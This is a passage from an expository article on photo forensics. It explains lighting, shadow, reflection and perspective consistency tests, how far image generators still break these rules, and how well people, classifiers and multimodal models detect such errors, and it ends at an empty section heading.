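A photograph gives I but usually not N. The outline of an object is an exception. There the surface is just turning out of view, so N lies flat in the image plane, at right angles to the outline, and its depth component is zero. The formula becomes

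I = L_x N_x + L_y N_y + A.

This equation has only three unknowns, so three points on the outline are enough to solve it, and with more points an analyst can use least squares. Because the depth component L_z has dropped out, the analyst can find the direction of the light in the picture but not whether it comes from in front of the object or behind it.

Suppose the edge of a grey ball has a brightness of 150 on the right, 190 at the top and 220 halfway between. Solving the three equations gives L_x ≈ 101, L_y ≈ 141 and A ≈ 49, so the light comes from the upper right, about 54 degrees above the horizontal. If a second ball in the same picture gave 120 degrees, which is to the upper left, the same light probably didn't illuminate both balls.

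The estimate is sensitive to the material. If a paler patch of paint at the top of the first ball raised the reading there by a fifth, to 228, the estimated direction would change from 54 degrees to 72. Measuring more points would reduce the effect, but a person's outline usually runs across skin, hair and several fabrics. *Handling Multiple Materials for Exposure of Digital Forgeries using 2-D Lighting Environments* (Riess, Unberath and colleagues, 2016) describes the original approach as a proof of principle whose strict assumptions limit its practical use.

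### Describing complex lighting with a few numbers

Most scenes have more than one source of light. Even outdoors, the sky and nearby walls contribute. Johnson and Farid (2007) extended the approach to complex lighting by approximating it with a small number of coefficients. Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, sets out the full three-dimensional version. If N = (x, y, z), and each coefficient absorbs the fixed constants, the brightness is

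I = c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃z + c₄xy + c₅xz + c₆yz + c₇(3z² − 1) + c₈(x² − y²).

The first coefficient describes the ambient light. The next three describe how much light comes from the right or left, above or below, and front or back, and the other five describe finer variation. Nine numbers are enough because each point on a matte surface collects light from half of all directions. This blurs out detail in the lighting, so brightness changes only gradually with the direction the surface faces.

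The formula is linear in the coefficients, so an analyst can find them by least squares from nine or more points on each person or object and then compare the results. On an outline, z is zero, so the terms with z, xz and yz vanish and 3z² − 1 becomes a constant, which leaves five coefficients to estimate.

All nine require the object's three-dimensional shape. This shape is easy to find for a ball, because a pixel's position within the circle determines N. For a face, software can fit a three-dimensional model to the picture. Seuffert, Stamminger and Riess (2018) note that another group had proposed automating the whole procedure for faces. But in *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, a later article for the Content Authenticity Initiative, Farid says that fitting the models can take time and manual work.

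The outline method also applies to paintings. In *Recent developments in computer aided analysis of lighting in realist fine art*, Stork and Johnson discuss it as a tool for studying how painters lit their scenes. Inconsistent lighting in a painting is evidence of how the artist worked rather than a sign of forgery.

### Joining shading with shadows

An analyst who tests shadows and shading separately might find each consistent on its own, even though the two imply different lights. *Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2014) therefore combines both in one linear program. Shadows and shading each constrain where the image of a distant point light can lie, and if no position satisfies all the constraints, the picture is inconsistent.

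Checking shading as well as shadows helps when a composite has few usable shadows. A person cropped at the waist may cast no visible shadow on the ground, but the face and clothes still have shading. It also makes forgery harder, because a forger who has made all the shadows consistent would still have to repaint the shading to match.

The combined 2014 method assumes a distant light, such as the sun, whereas the 2013 test also works for a nearby lamp. Kee's doctoral dissertation, *Photo Forensics from Partial Constraints* (2013), compares shadows with shading even when the analyst knows only part of an object's shape. This matters because few objects in ordinary photographs are perfect spheres.

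### What happens under other kinds of light

The shadow test assumes a single dominant light. With two lamps, each object usually casts two shadows, so the analyst can tell that the assumption is false. The problem is harder to notice in a room where one lamp reaches only the left half and another only the right. Each object then has a single shadow, but the shadows on the two sides point to different lights, so an authentic photo fails the test. Farid advises applying the test only within a region that clearly shares one light.

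Diffuse light under thick cloud leaves no clear shadow edges, so the analyst has nothing to mark and the test is inconclusive. A large window blurs the edges of shadows, and the lines lead back to various parts of the window instead of a single point. Kee's dissertation extends the shadow test to such area lights. For mild blur, wider wedges may be enough.

Shading works better under these conditions, because two distant lamps or a grey sky just give another set of nine coefficients. But the comparison assumes that the same light reaches both people. If one of them stands under a tree or next to a lamp, the two sets of coefficients will differ even in an authentic photo.

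Kee and colleagues list indoor scenes taken with a flash among the cases their shadow test covers, since a flash is often the one dominant light. The test is more useful when the flash is farther from the lens. If a flash sits a distance h to the side of the lens, an object at depth Z casts a shadow on a wall at depth W that appears fh(1/Z − 1/W) away from the object in the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, an object two metres away and a wall at three metres, a phone's flash one centimetre from the lens shifts the shadow by only 5 pixels, so the object hides almost all of it. A flash on a bracket 30 centimetres from the lens shifts the shadow by 150 pixels, which is easily enough for the test.

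The shading methods work poorly with a flash at any of these distances. A flash's light weakens with the square of the distance, so a person two metres away receives four times as much as one four metres away, but the model treats both as receiving the same amount. A flash close to the lens also lights a person's outline only at a grazing angle, so the outline gives almost no information about where the light is.

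### Does a person still have to choose the points?

Kee and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their method "lets humans do what computers are poor at — understanding scene content". The computer judges whether the geometry is valid, which people do poorly. Analysts who disagree can then debate whether a particular shadow belongs to a particular object, which is usually much easier to settle than whether the lighting looks right. Benefunder's *Using geometric content analysis to detect doctored photos*, an undated profile of O'Brien's research, says algorithms might one day replace the analyst.

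Computers can now do part of the analyst's job. *Instance Shadow Detection* (2019) introduced a program that finds individual shadows, pairs them with the objects that cast them, and estimates a light direction for each pair. *FastInstShadow* (Inoue and Miyamoto, 2025) made the pairing more accurate. Its best version scored 38.7 out of 100 on a standard set of photos, against 35.3 for the best earlier program, on a measure of how well a program outlines shadows and objects and matches them correctly. On more complex scenes it scored only 21.0.

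These programs could in principle supply the wedges. A wedge only has to cover the object, so a correct pair of outlines is enough to draw one, although it may be too wide to exclude much. A wrong pair is worse because it can make an authentic photo look inconsistent. Overlapping shadows are an obvious source of such errors. *SpatialCast* (2026), a set of test scenes for AI models, deliberately includes pairs of objects whose shadows merge, so the visible edge can depend on both objects.

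*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) describes a test that no longer needs an analyst. Software outlines the objects and shadows, and a neural network trained on such outlines scores how consistent they are. This makes the test fast enough for large numbers of pictures, but it produces only a score, which a sceptic can't dispute by pointing to a badly drawn line.

Multimodal models can recognise what is in a scene, but they judge the direction of shadows too imprecisely to replace the person. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them on real photographs. The best model could tell whether a visible shadow fell to the left or the right 92% of the time, close to the human score of 98%. But when asked for the direction as an hour on a clock face, the best model was exactly right only 31% of the time. Even a correct answer would be far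 too coarse, because an hour on the clock is 30 degrees and the test can detect a difference of 3.6 degrees. The models also did poorly at the computer's half of the job. Shown a correct shadow and one pointing the wrong way, the best model picked the correct one 63% of the time, compared with 91% for people and 50% for guessing.

A sensible design would therefore use AI only to find the shadows and leave the geometry to ordinary code. *ClueAegis* (2026), a detector built around a multimodal model, is a step toward this because it uses separate programs to extract shadows and outline objects. Other systems with tools don't examine shadows this way. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025) gives a model twelve forensic methods to choose from, but they search for traces in the pixels, such as unusual noise. For now, software can propose the pairs, but an analyst still needs to check each one before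 calling a photo false.

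## Do image generators still break these rules, and can software catch them?

A forger who pastes a car from one photo into a street scene from another has to match the lighting. An image generator produces the whole picture at once, so the shadows could in principle all be consistent. Whether the geometric tests still catch generated images depends on how much geometry the generators have learned from their training images.

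### The 2022 baseline

In 2022 Farid tested DALL·E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, on subjects that suit the geometric tests. He generated 25 pictures of each.

- **Kitchens with a tiled floor.** The lines between the tiles met at a vanishing point to within a few pixels. The edges of the countertop met somewhere else, and not even on the floor's vanishing line. All 25 kitchens had this fault.
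- **Three cubes on a sunny sidewalk.** The shadows were crisp and looked plausible, but in none of the 25 pictures could they all come from one light. When Farid asked for a cloudy day instead, the shadows disappeared, as they should. The generator had learned when shadows appear but not exactly where they fall.
- **A toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror.** In 22 of the 25 pictures, the reflection obviously didn't belong to the scene. Farid measured two pictures with more plausible reflections, and both failed. He suspected that mirrors were rarer in the training pictures.

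The samples are small, but the results are one-sided. If one in nine of the generator's cube pictures were consistent, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing 25 failures in a row. Farid also tried other prompts and got similar results.

Farid thought it might be only a matter of time before generators got perspective fully right. Google had found that enlarging its generator Parti from 350 million to 20 billion parameters made its pictures much more realistic.

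### Where generators stand now

*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models handle the physical side effects of an edit. A model asked to remove a lamp, for example, should also remove its shadow, its reflection and the light it casts. The test has 900 editing tasks. For each one, people marked the region where evidence of the side effects should appear. GPT-5, a multimodal model from OpenAI, wrote four or five yes-or-no questions about that region, and people reviewed them. GPT-5 also answers the questions about each edited picture. The editing model's score is the share of GPT-5's answers that match the expected ones.

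A revised version of the test covers two successive models each from Google (Nano Banana) and OpenAI (GPT-Image). The scores are percentages:

| Model | Overall | Light propagation | Light sources | Reflection | Refraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 60 | 60 | 59 | 66 | 54 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 66 | 61 | 71 | 70 | 57 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 61 | 61 | 66 | 62 | 59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 67 | 63 | 73 | 68 | 62 |

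Each newer model scores about six points higher than its predecessor overall, but less than two points higher on light propagation, the category that covers shadows. The best model still fails a third of the checks.

Each picture is scored on several questions, and a missing shadow can lower the score as much as one that points the wrong way, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that 37% of the pictures contain an impossible shadow. The judge also sees only an enlarged crop of the edited region, so it can't compare a shadow there with one on the far side of the scene. Farid's kitchens would probably have scored well on such a test, because each part was fine by itself.

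GPT-5 is also a poor judge of shadows. When Morita and colleagues had it choose between a correct shadow and one pointing the wrong way, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. So either the generators or the judge could be the reason scores on light propagation have barely improved. Random answers would give every model about 50%, but a weaker model called DiMOO scored only 29% on light sources, so GPT-5 isn't just guessing. It may well miss shadows that point the wrong way, though, and those errors matter most to the geometric test.

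*PICABench* covers edits to existing pictures. For pictures made from scratch, *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) graded 18 generators on 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the best overall score, 65.2 on the English prompts, but even the best models scored below 44 on Physical Logic. The grades come from a judge model trained on ratings by 80 professionals from art academies, so they reflect trained visual judgment rather than physical measurement.

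Image generators still make mistakes with mirrors. *Fill My Mirror* tested models by having them fill in blanked-out mirrors in pictures. The results from FLUX.1 Fill and Qwen-Image-Edit often looked good but put a bed or a door in the wrong place. Filling in a mirror is harder than making a picture from scratch because the room is already fixed, while a generator that starts with nothing can produce a room whose reflection is easy to get right. An analyst can therefore expect more errors in a real photo with an AI-filled mirror than in a wholly generated one. Many of these errors are impossible to check, though. In the test's synthetic scenes, only 15% of the mirror's pixels on average showed something that was also visible directly.

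Software that adds shadows to pasted objects has a similar problem. According to *MultiShadow* (2026), earlier tools based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, often omit shadows or give several objects shadows that are inconsistent with each other. The paper's own method predicts a layout for the shadows, then generates them all together.

Physical errors were therefore still common in the models tested in 2025 and 2026. But none of these scores is comparable to Farid's figure, the share of pictures that failed a measurement. The closest equivalent is Amped Software's small test, in which four of ten Midjourney images had inconsistent reflections.

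### Training the errors away

In *ControlVP*, Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2025) show buildings whose parallel edges lead to different vanishing points in pictures from DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and in a video frame from OpenAI's Sora. They also built a tool that repairs such errors. The user taps the correct vanishing point, then marks where the edge of a building should run and where it runs now. The tool repaints only the area between those two lines.

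The group trained the tool on 50,024 street views of London with known vanishing points. They added a penalty for bad perspective to the usual training objective. To calculate it, the program adds up the strength of the edges in the real photo that point almost exactly at a vanishing point, does the same for the model's version, and squares the difference. Edges that slightly miss the vanishing point count for little, so the model has to get the angle right.

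The tool raised the share of vanishing points within 3 degrees of their target from 61% to 73% for pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 70% to 77% for FLUX.1-dev, and from 76% to 89% for PixArt-α.

The starting value of 61% doesn't mean that 61% of Stable Diffusion's pictures had correct perspective, since the group had marked wrong outlines in the test pictures. The program that looks for vanishing points may find several in one picture, and the scoring uses the one closest to the target, so a picture with one correct set of edges and one wrong set can count as correct.

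A tolerance of 3 degrees is also generous. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vanishing point that belongs in the middle of the picture could be 52 pixels off and still count as correct, so a repaired picture could still fail a careful analyst's test. DALL·E 2's floor tiles were already accurate to within a few pixels. The tool also works only on buildings, and someone has to notice the error first.

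*iADD* (2026) fine-tunes the generator itself with a reward based on vanishing points. The reward goes up, and people in a user study preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures. However, the reward relies on line-detection software that, according to the paper, favours sharper, more structured images, so some of the gain may come from clearer lines rather than better perspective.

Pu and colleagues trained models on examples instead of using a penalty or reward. They had a video model animate generated scenes and used the first and last frames of each clip as a before-and-after pair, collecting about 105,000 pairs. Training Qwen-Image-Edit on them raised its score on reflections from 63% to 71% but lowered its score on light propagation from 63% to 61%. Training another model, FLUX.1 Kontext, on 400,000 pairs from real videos made it slightly worse overall. The synthetic pairs were designed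 around physical changes, which seems to have mattered more than whether the footage was real.

Any geometric test that software can run and score can be used in training like this, so an automatic detector built on such a test may help remove the errors it relies on.

### Geometry without a model of the scene

Farid had reason to expect geometric errors from DALL·E 2. A conventional 3D rendering program stores the shape of every object and the positions of the lights and camera, and computes the picture from them. This makes perspective and simple shadows correct, so a geometric test can't distinguish a careful rendering from a photograph. DALL·E 2 had no such explicit model of the scene. It learned what kitchens look like from pictures, and nothing ensured that the countertop and the floor had consistent perspective.

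Errors are likely for this reason, but generators can still contain some geometric information. Morita and colleagues removed an object's shadow from scenes and had an image generator draw it back in. A multimodal model judged the direction better from the drawn shadow than from the scene alone. The generator must have used cues elsewhere in the picture, such as the shadows of other objects.

The 2023 paper *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* attributes the difficulty to distance, because correct perspective requires details at opposite ends of a picture to match closely. The researchers concluded that generators of the time couldn't do this, and speculated that more training data wouldn't help without a different structure. Farid thought that scale might be enough. Later results don't settle the question, because newer models have improved overall but their shadow scores have barely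 moved, and the judge that assigns those scores is unreliable.

Software can also add the missing geometry. The method in *Fill My Mirror* estimates the room's 3D shape from the picture, reflects it across the plane of the mirror and renders the result in Blender, an ordinary 3D program. A generator then fills in whatever the estimate couldn't supply. On the synthetic scenes, this method beat every other one tested on every measure. Many generators lack a 3D model because of how people have built them so far, so an analyst can't count on that lasting.

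### Three classifiers that never saw the pixels

If generators keep making the same kinds of geometric errors, software might find them without an analyst. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* tested this. The researchers collected 400,000 photos of rooms and 125,000 of streets, used software to caption each one, and gave the captions to the generators, so the real and generated pictures showed similar things.

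The researchers then had to rule out ordinary pixel traces. They trained a standard classifier on the pixels of real photos and of pictures from the generator Kandinsky 3. For indoor scenes, it separated real from generated pictures almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen generated picture as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They set aside for testing the pictures on which this classifier did no better than chance and those it got wrong. A detector that still works on these pictures must be using something the pixel classifier missed.

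They trained three new classifiers, each of which saw only one kind of derived information:

- outlines of the objects and their shadows
- a perspective field, which gives each pixel's orientation relative to the vertical and the horizon
- the straight line segments in the picture

The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 across the test sets. On the pictures where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the best results were 0.82 for rooms, 0.84 for streets and 0.80 for a mixture. An AUC of 0.82 means that when a real picture is paired with a generated one, the real one gets the more suspicious score in almost one pair in five.

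The three classifiers partly complement each other. Of about 19,600 indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, 54% were flagged by all three and 98% by at least one. The line and perspective classifiers tended to flag the same pictures, while the shadow classifier followed a different pattern. But the 98% measures only sensitivity, the share of generated pictures caught. Flagging a picture whenever at least one classifier does also means including every false alarm that any of them raises on real photos.

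The classifiers were trained only on pictures from the image generator Kandinsky, but they also worked on pictures from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL. They did not work on pictures from DeepFloyd IF. Classifiers trained on DeepFloyd's pictures did, but they performed poorly on pictures from the other generators.

All of these generators date from 2023, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The paper's full title includes the claim that generative models don't know projective geometry "for now". Its AUCs were measured on those older models, so anyone who wants to use such a classifier on pictures from GPT Image 2 would have to test it again.

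### Testing the highlights

Highlights, the bright spots on shiny surfaces, also follow physical laws. Kumari, Behrouzi and colleagues, in *Light2Lie*, presented a detector based on them at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. It uses a standard model from computer graphics that treats a surface as a field of tiny mirrors. The strength of the highlight at a point is

s = DGF / (N · V).

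D describes how many of the tiny mirrors have the right tilt to send light to the camera, G how much of that light their neighbours let through, and F how much light each mirror reflects. N is the direction perpendicular to the surface and V the direction to the camera. F depends on the angle:

F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − H · V)⁵.

H is the direction halfway between the light and the camera, and F₀ is the share of light that the material reflects when light hits it head-on. For glass, F₀ is about 0.04, so each surface of a window pane reflects about 4% of head-on light. At a shallow angle, where H · V is 0.2, the formula gives about 35%, which is why a shop window looks much more like a mirror from the side.

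In *Light2Lie*, Kumari and colleagues trained a neural network to output an F₀, a measure of reflectivity, near 0.04 for every real picture and near 0.96 for every generated one, on the theory that generated surfaces look smoother and more reflective. The target for a real photo of a chrome kettle is therefore 0.04, although chrome reflects most of the light that hits it. The program derives surface shape from local texture and contrast, and constructs the directions of the light and the camera from the same information, so it never measures where the light in the scene comes from. A physical test would estimate the material, the surface and the light from the picture and check whether they could produce its highlights.

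Kumari and colleagues compared versions of their detector on a set of pictures from the generator StyleGAN. The version that used only F₀ and the version that used the full highlight score s were both right 98.07% of the time, so the rest of the optics added no accuracy. General visual features alone reached 89.93%. The network that outputs F₀ takes those same general features as input and learned directly from the labels "real" and "fake", so it is more accurate to call it an ordinary classifier whose output is named after a physical quantity. Kumari and colleagues conclude instead that the detector relies on physical characteristics.

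When the detector trained and tested on pictures from the same generator, its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%. It did much worse on pictures from DreamStudio, which the group used to test it on an unfamiliar source:

| Kind of picture | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 75% | 49% |
| Disasters | 67% | 58% |
| Instagram | 45% | 81% |
| News | 20% | 95% |
| Pixiv (an art-sharing site) | 47% | 65% |

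In every row, the two numbers average between 56% and 63%, and guessing would give 50%. DreamStudio is a commercial interface to Stable Diffusion, so it isn't an unusual source. The detector missed four out of five fake news pictures. Kumari and colleagues blame compression, downsampling and professional editing, which remove the fine texture the detector needs.

The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, but two of them can't be right. The F1 score for news is given as 69%, but a detector with a sensitivity of 20% can't score above 33%, even with no false alarms. The Instagram score is also too high for its sensitivity.

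### Comparing several views of one scene

Two photos of the same rigid object must be consistent with a single shape. Generated views may be inconsistent because most generators have no mechanism for keeping the object the same from one picture to the next. A shop that asks for a second photo from another angle can therefore check the two against each other, even if each looks fine by itself.

Staelens, Mareen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets*, built a dataset for this problem. They took 1,029 scanned household objects, warped a small part of each, and rendered both versions from 24 viewpoints. An inconsistent pair combines a view of the original with a view of the warped version. The two viewpoints can be up to 120 degrees apart, so one picture can hide much of what the other shows.

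DEFECt3R first estimates which pixels in the two pictures show the same point on the object. It then compares numerical descriptions of the two pixels in each matching pair and uses a small neural network to classify whether the difference indicates a change in shape. The program produces a map of suspicious areas that an analyst can check.

The program's AUC for whole pairs was 0.71, clearly better than the roughly 0.5 of two existing methods but not good enough for practical use. At the threshold the group chose, DEFECt3R caught 84% of the inconsistent pairs, but only 39% of its flags were correct. Roughly 32% of the pairs were inconsistent, so it must also have flagged about 60% of the consistent ones. Many errors occurred because the program matched the wrong parts of the two pictures. When it was given the true camera positions, its AUC rose to 0.74.

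All of these pictures are renderings of deliberately warped objects. Staelens and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of real image generators may look different.

### Physics or habit?

A classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of training pictures. If generators tend to draw rooms with fewer lines than real rooms have, a line classifier can use that difference, even though a room with few lines doesn't violate any law of optics.

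*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* reports that simple statistics alone, such as the number and average length of the lines or the number of shadows, separated real from generated pictures with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75. The two groups also differed in their typical angles relative to the horizon, but those angles depend on how the photographer tilts the camera, which doesn't break any rule.

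The full classifiers did better than these statistics, so they probably learned something more. Heat maps of the areas that influenced them often highlight real errors, such as two cars with shadows in different directions. In other pictures, the researchers call the highlighted problem plausible but difficult to check. The classifiers' failure on DeepFloyd also suggests that they rely heavily on the habits of particular generators. Lines that miss their vanishing point are wrong whichever generator drew them, so a classifier that tested perspective should work on any generator that makes such errors. DeepFloyd may make different errors, but that would mean the classifier had learned to spot a particular set of errors instead of learning the underlying rule.

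Staelens and colleagues ran a better experiment, which separates the unusual from the impossible by including pairs in which both pictures show the same warped object. A warped mug looks odd, but two views of it can be consistent. An older method, MEt3R, flagged 64% of the inconsistent pixels and 61% of the pixels in areas that were only warped, so it could hardly distinguish the two. DEFECt3R flagged 21% of the inconsistent pixels and 1.5% of the warped ones. It misses most of the inconsistent area, and only 14% of the pixels it flags are inconsistent, but it rarely mistakes a strange shape for a disagreement between the views.

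Rendering software would allow the same experiment with single pictures. A tester could render a street with correct shadows, then render it again with one shadow turned by 40 degrees. Both pictures are synthetic and almost identical in style, but only the second is physically inconsistent. If a classifier flags both pictures or neither, it isn't judging them by their shadows.

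## Can people and multimodal models see physical errors without measuring?

Most people judge a picture without measuring anything in it. A shop assistant, for example, looks at a refund photo for a few seconds, or uploads it to a multimodal model and reads its verdict and brief reasons. Without measurement, the person and the model can detect an incorrect shadow or reflection only if it looks wrong.

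### How large a shadow error has to be before people notice

In *Image forensic analyses that elude the human visual system*, Farid and Bravo (2010) showed people computer-generated scenes of simple geometric objects. Some scenes had a single light, and others combined shadows from two different light positions. When the shadows ran in opposite directions, people spotted the false scenes with nearly 100% accuracy. When both light positions were on the same side of the room, they did little better than guessing. Farid and Bravo ran similar experiments on reflections and perspective, and concluded that people are poor at spotting simple geometric errors in all three.

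Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) used more realistic pictures in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* They rendered city streets under a single sun, removed the shadow of one lamppost, and pasted in the shadow that the same lamppost would cast if the light were 800 metres further to the left or right. Each of 102 people judged four scenes, two of which were altered. The program highlighted the lamppost and set no time limit, so the task was easier than it would be for an ordinary viewer, who first has to find the suspicious shadow.

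Even so, people were right only 61% of the time. They accepted 75% of the consistent scenes but flagged 46% of the altered ones. Their confidence in an answer did not predict whether it was correct.

In two further experiments, people were asked to move the shadow to its correct position. When they could rotate it freely around the base of the lamppost, they placed it within 10 degrees of the correct position 51% of the time, whereas random placement would do so about 6% of the time. Letting people resize the shadow as well made little difference (46%).

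A rotated shadow no longer has quite the right shape, which may have helped people reject some positions. The researchers therefore rendered 21 versions of each street, lighting the lamppost from a different place each time, so that every shadow was physically possible for the lamppost. People scrolled through 11 of these versions and picked the correct one 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. They picked the correct one or a direct neighbour 55% of the time. People evidently have a rough idea of where a shadow should fall, but a forger who places a shadow approximately right will fool many of them.

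Nightingale and colleagues also looked at which errors people caught in the first experiment. The angle in the picture between the false shadow and the correct one predicted whether people noticed the error. The distance used in the geometric test, which is how far the line through the lamppost and its shadow passes from the light, did not. People therefore seem to compare how shadows look instead of tracing them back to the light, but this evidence is weak because the experiment had only eight altered scenes.

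### How well people spot a false reflection

For reflections, the group rendered a street sign next to a shiny building front and replaced the sign's reflection with one from a version in which the sign stood several metres further along the street. They repeated the experiment with different geometry:

| People | Distance of the vanishing point from the picture's centre | Average error in angle | Altered scenes flagged | Consistent scenes accepted | Correct overall |
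|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 1,386 pixels | 1° | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| 120 | 660 pixels | 2.4° | 55% | 68% | 62% |
| 97 | 660 pixels | 3.5° | 75% | 72% | 73% |

The first version is hard for an analyst too. A line that is one degree off misses a point 1,386 pixels away by only about 24 pixels, so the analyst would have to place marks precisely. But even in the easiest version, people misjudged more than a quarter of the scenes.

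In the pooled results from all 296 people, scores were slightly better for errors of the same size when the vanishing point was farther from the picture. If people were locating that point, they should have done better when it was closer. Each extra degree of error roughly doubled the odds of a better score. So people appear to judge reflections by their appearance too.

People probably do worse in everyday life than these figures suggest. The participants knew which object to examine and spent an average of 17 to 57 seconds on each picture, depending on the experiment. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017), people tested on real photographs performed close to chance overall. Even people who correctly called a photo manipulated often couldn't say where. Clutter may be part of the reason, because objects with many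 parts can hide distortions. People with metamorphopsia, a condition that distorts vision, often don't notice it in everyday life.

### Why vision tolerates impossible light

Several researchers think the visual system treats shadows as noise. To recognise a chair in morning sun and under a ceiling lamp, it has to discount the lighting, so it may identify shadows early and then discard them. In one experiment, people took longer to notice a change to a shadow than a change to an object, even when the shadow mattered to the meaning of the scene. If the brain discards this information, people never learn what correct shadows look like. This could explain why highlighting the lamppost didn't help more.

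However, people can notice the direction of light. Enns and Rensink showed in 1990 that people rapidly find a cube lit from a different side than the cubes around it. But identical cubes are easy to compare. On a street, objects have different shapes and their shadows fall on different surfaces, so the viewer first has to work out which part of a shadow belongs to which part of an object.

Attention is another possible cause. According to coherence theory, people build a detailed representation only of the objects they need for the task at hand, and the impression of a complete, detailed scene is an illusion. This explains well why people miss errors they aren't looking for, but it is less convincing for the lampposts and street signs, which participants had been told to look at.

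The simplest explanation may be that the task requires geometry people can't do by eye. In all the shadow scenes of the first experiment, the light was outside the frame, so a viewer would have had to extend several lines past the edge of the picture and estimate where they cross. Nightingale and colleagues conclude that the visual system doesn't do this automatically and that people don't think to do it deliberately.

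People also hold mistaken beliefs about mirrors. When asked to mark on a floor plan where a person walking past a mirror would first see their own reflection, they tend to choose a point before the mirror's edge, where it would not yet be visible. They still use real mirrors well when driving or combing their hair, probably because they can see the reflection and don't have to predict it.

It is an open question whether training would help people spot physical errors by eye. Kee and colleagues trained five people in an hour, and all five managed to analyse a scene, but software did the geometry for them.

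People can spot some physical errors by thinking about the scene, without using geometry. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, a doctored selfie of Veerender Jubbal, an innocent Canadian man, circulated as a picture of one of the attackers. In the original, he stands in front of a mirror and holds the iPad that is taking the picture. The forger replaced the iPad with a Quran, so the mirror no longer shows a camera. The picture still fooled major news outlets. An Indian couple claimed to have photographed themselves on the summit of Everest at 6:25 in the morning, but the shadows suggested a time closer to noon. Fellow climbers disputed the claim, and after an investigation Nepal banned the couple from climbing there for ten years.

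People rarely look for physical errors in pictures unless prompted. When Kasra, Shen and O'Brien asked people to judge photographs that accompanied news stories, the participants relied on the source and the caption and rarely mentioned light or shadows.

### Models notice a missing shadow but not a misplaced one

Multimodal models do poorly on a kind of shadow error that people find easy to spot. For the test described earlier, Morita and colleagues made false pictures by mirroring an object together with its shadow and leaving the background unchanged. This changed the shadow's direction by more than 90 degrees in 85% of the scenes. The task is therefore comparable to Farid and Bravo's easy condition, and people rarely chose the wrong picture. GPT-5 was barely better than guessing, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did only somewhat better.

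The researchers also showed the models one picture at a time and asked whether the shadow was physically consistent. All 21 models scored between 49.7% and 52.7%, while people scored 92.6%. GPT-5 answered yes 92% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no 77% of the time, whether or not the shadow was correct. A user who tried GPT-5 only on a few authentic photos, or Gemini only on a few fakes, would therefore think the model worked well.

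When the pictures appeared side by side, 11 of the 19 models with publicly available weights chose the same side in at least 90% of trials. The test showed every pair in both orders, so always choosing one side scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in both orders for 45.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it gets some information from the shadows.

The models did much better when the alternative was a picture with no shadow. The 19 open models chose the picture with the shadow 80% of the time on average, and the two best did so 93% of the time. They may have chosen it partly because it was more complete. Still, the contrast suggests they have learned that objects on the ground cast shadows, but not where the shadows should fall.

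Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. It lowered the open models' average scores on both versions of the question by about two percentage points or less. Even telling them to look at neighbouring shadows, the sky and the lighting made no difference. The researchers conclude that the models lack the necessary knowledge and that more reasoning can't replace it. They ran these tests in June 2026, so newer models may do better.

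### Mirrors, perspective and strange scenes

Tests of mirrors and perspective mostly measure how well models understand genuine pictures. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 14,140 questions about 1,011 pictures of real scenes with mirrors, windows, water and other reflective surfaces. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 40.1% correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 32.3%. People who saw only the ordinary colour pictures scored 85.0%, and guessing would give 14.1%.

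To check whether a reflection is in the right place, a forensic analyst must first match it to an object in the room, and one part of the test measures this skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 48% of these questions right and people got 82%, so an analyst can't yet leave the matching to the model. Working out where a reflected object really stands was harder, with no model scoring above 23%, compared with 79% for people.

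*MMPerspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 models on perspective tasks, such as locating a vanishing point or deciding whether two lines are parallel in the scene. It also cropped, flipped or partly masked the pictures in ways that left the correct answer unchanged. InternVL3-9B, a small open model, answered 43% of the ordinary questions correctly but scored only 7% on the robustness test, which requires a correct answer for the original and every altered version. A model that was using the lines in the picture should give the same answer after a harmless crop. These models are now old, and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

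Other benchmarks cover a broader range of oddities. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses 4,698 questions about generated pictures of counterintuitive scenes to test whether models describe what is there or what would normally be there. Such a scene can be strange but physically consistent. A camel in a supermarket, for example, could have correct shadows. *PhysVista* (2026) includes judgments of physical plausibility in videos rather than pictures, and concludes that models' understanding of physics remains incomplete.

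None of these four benchmarks tests whether a current frontier model can find the errors a forensic analyst looks for, such as a misplaced reflection or an edge that misses its vanishing point, in an otherwise correct picture. Of the cues in this section, only shadow direction has been tested this way.

### One scene with ten things wrong

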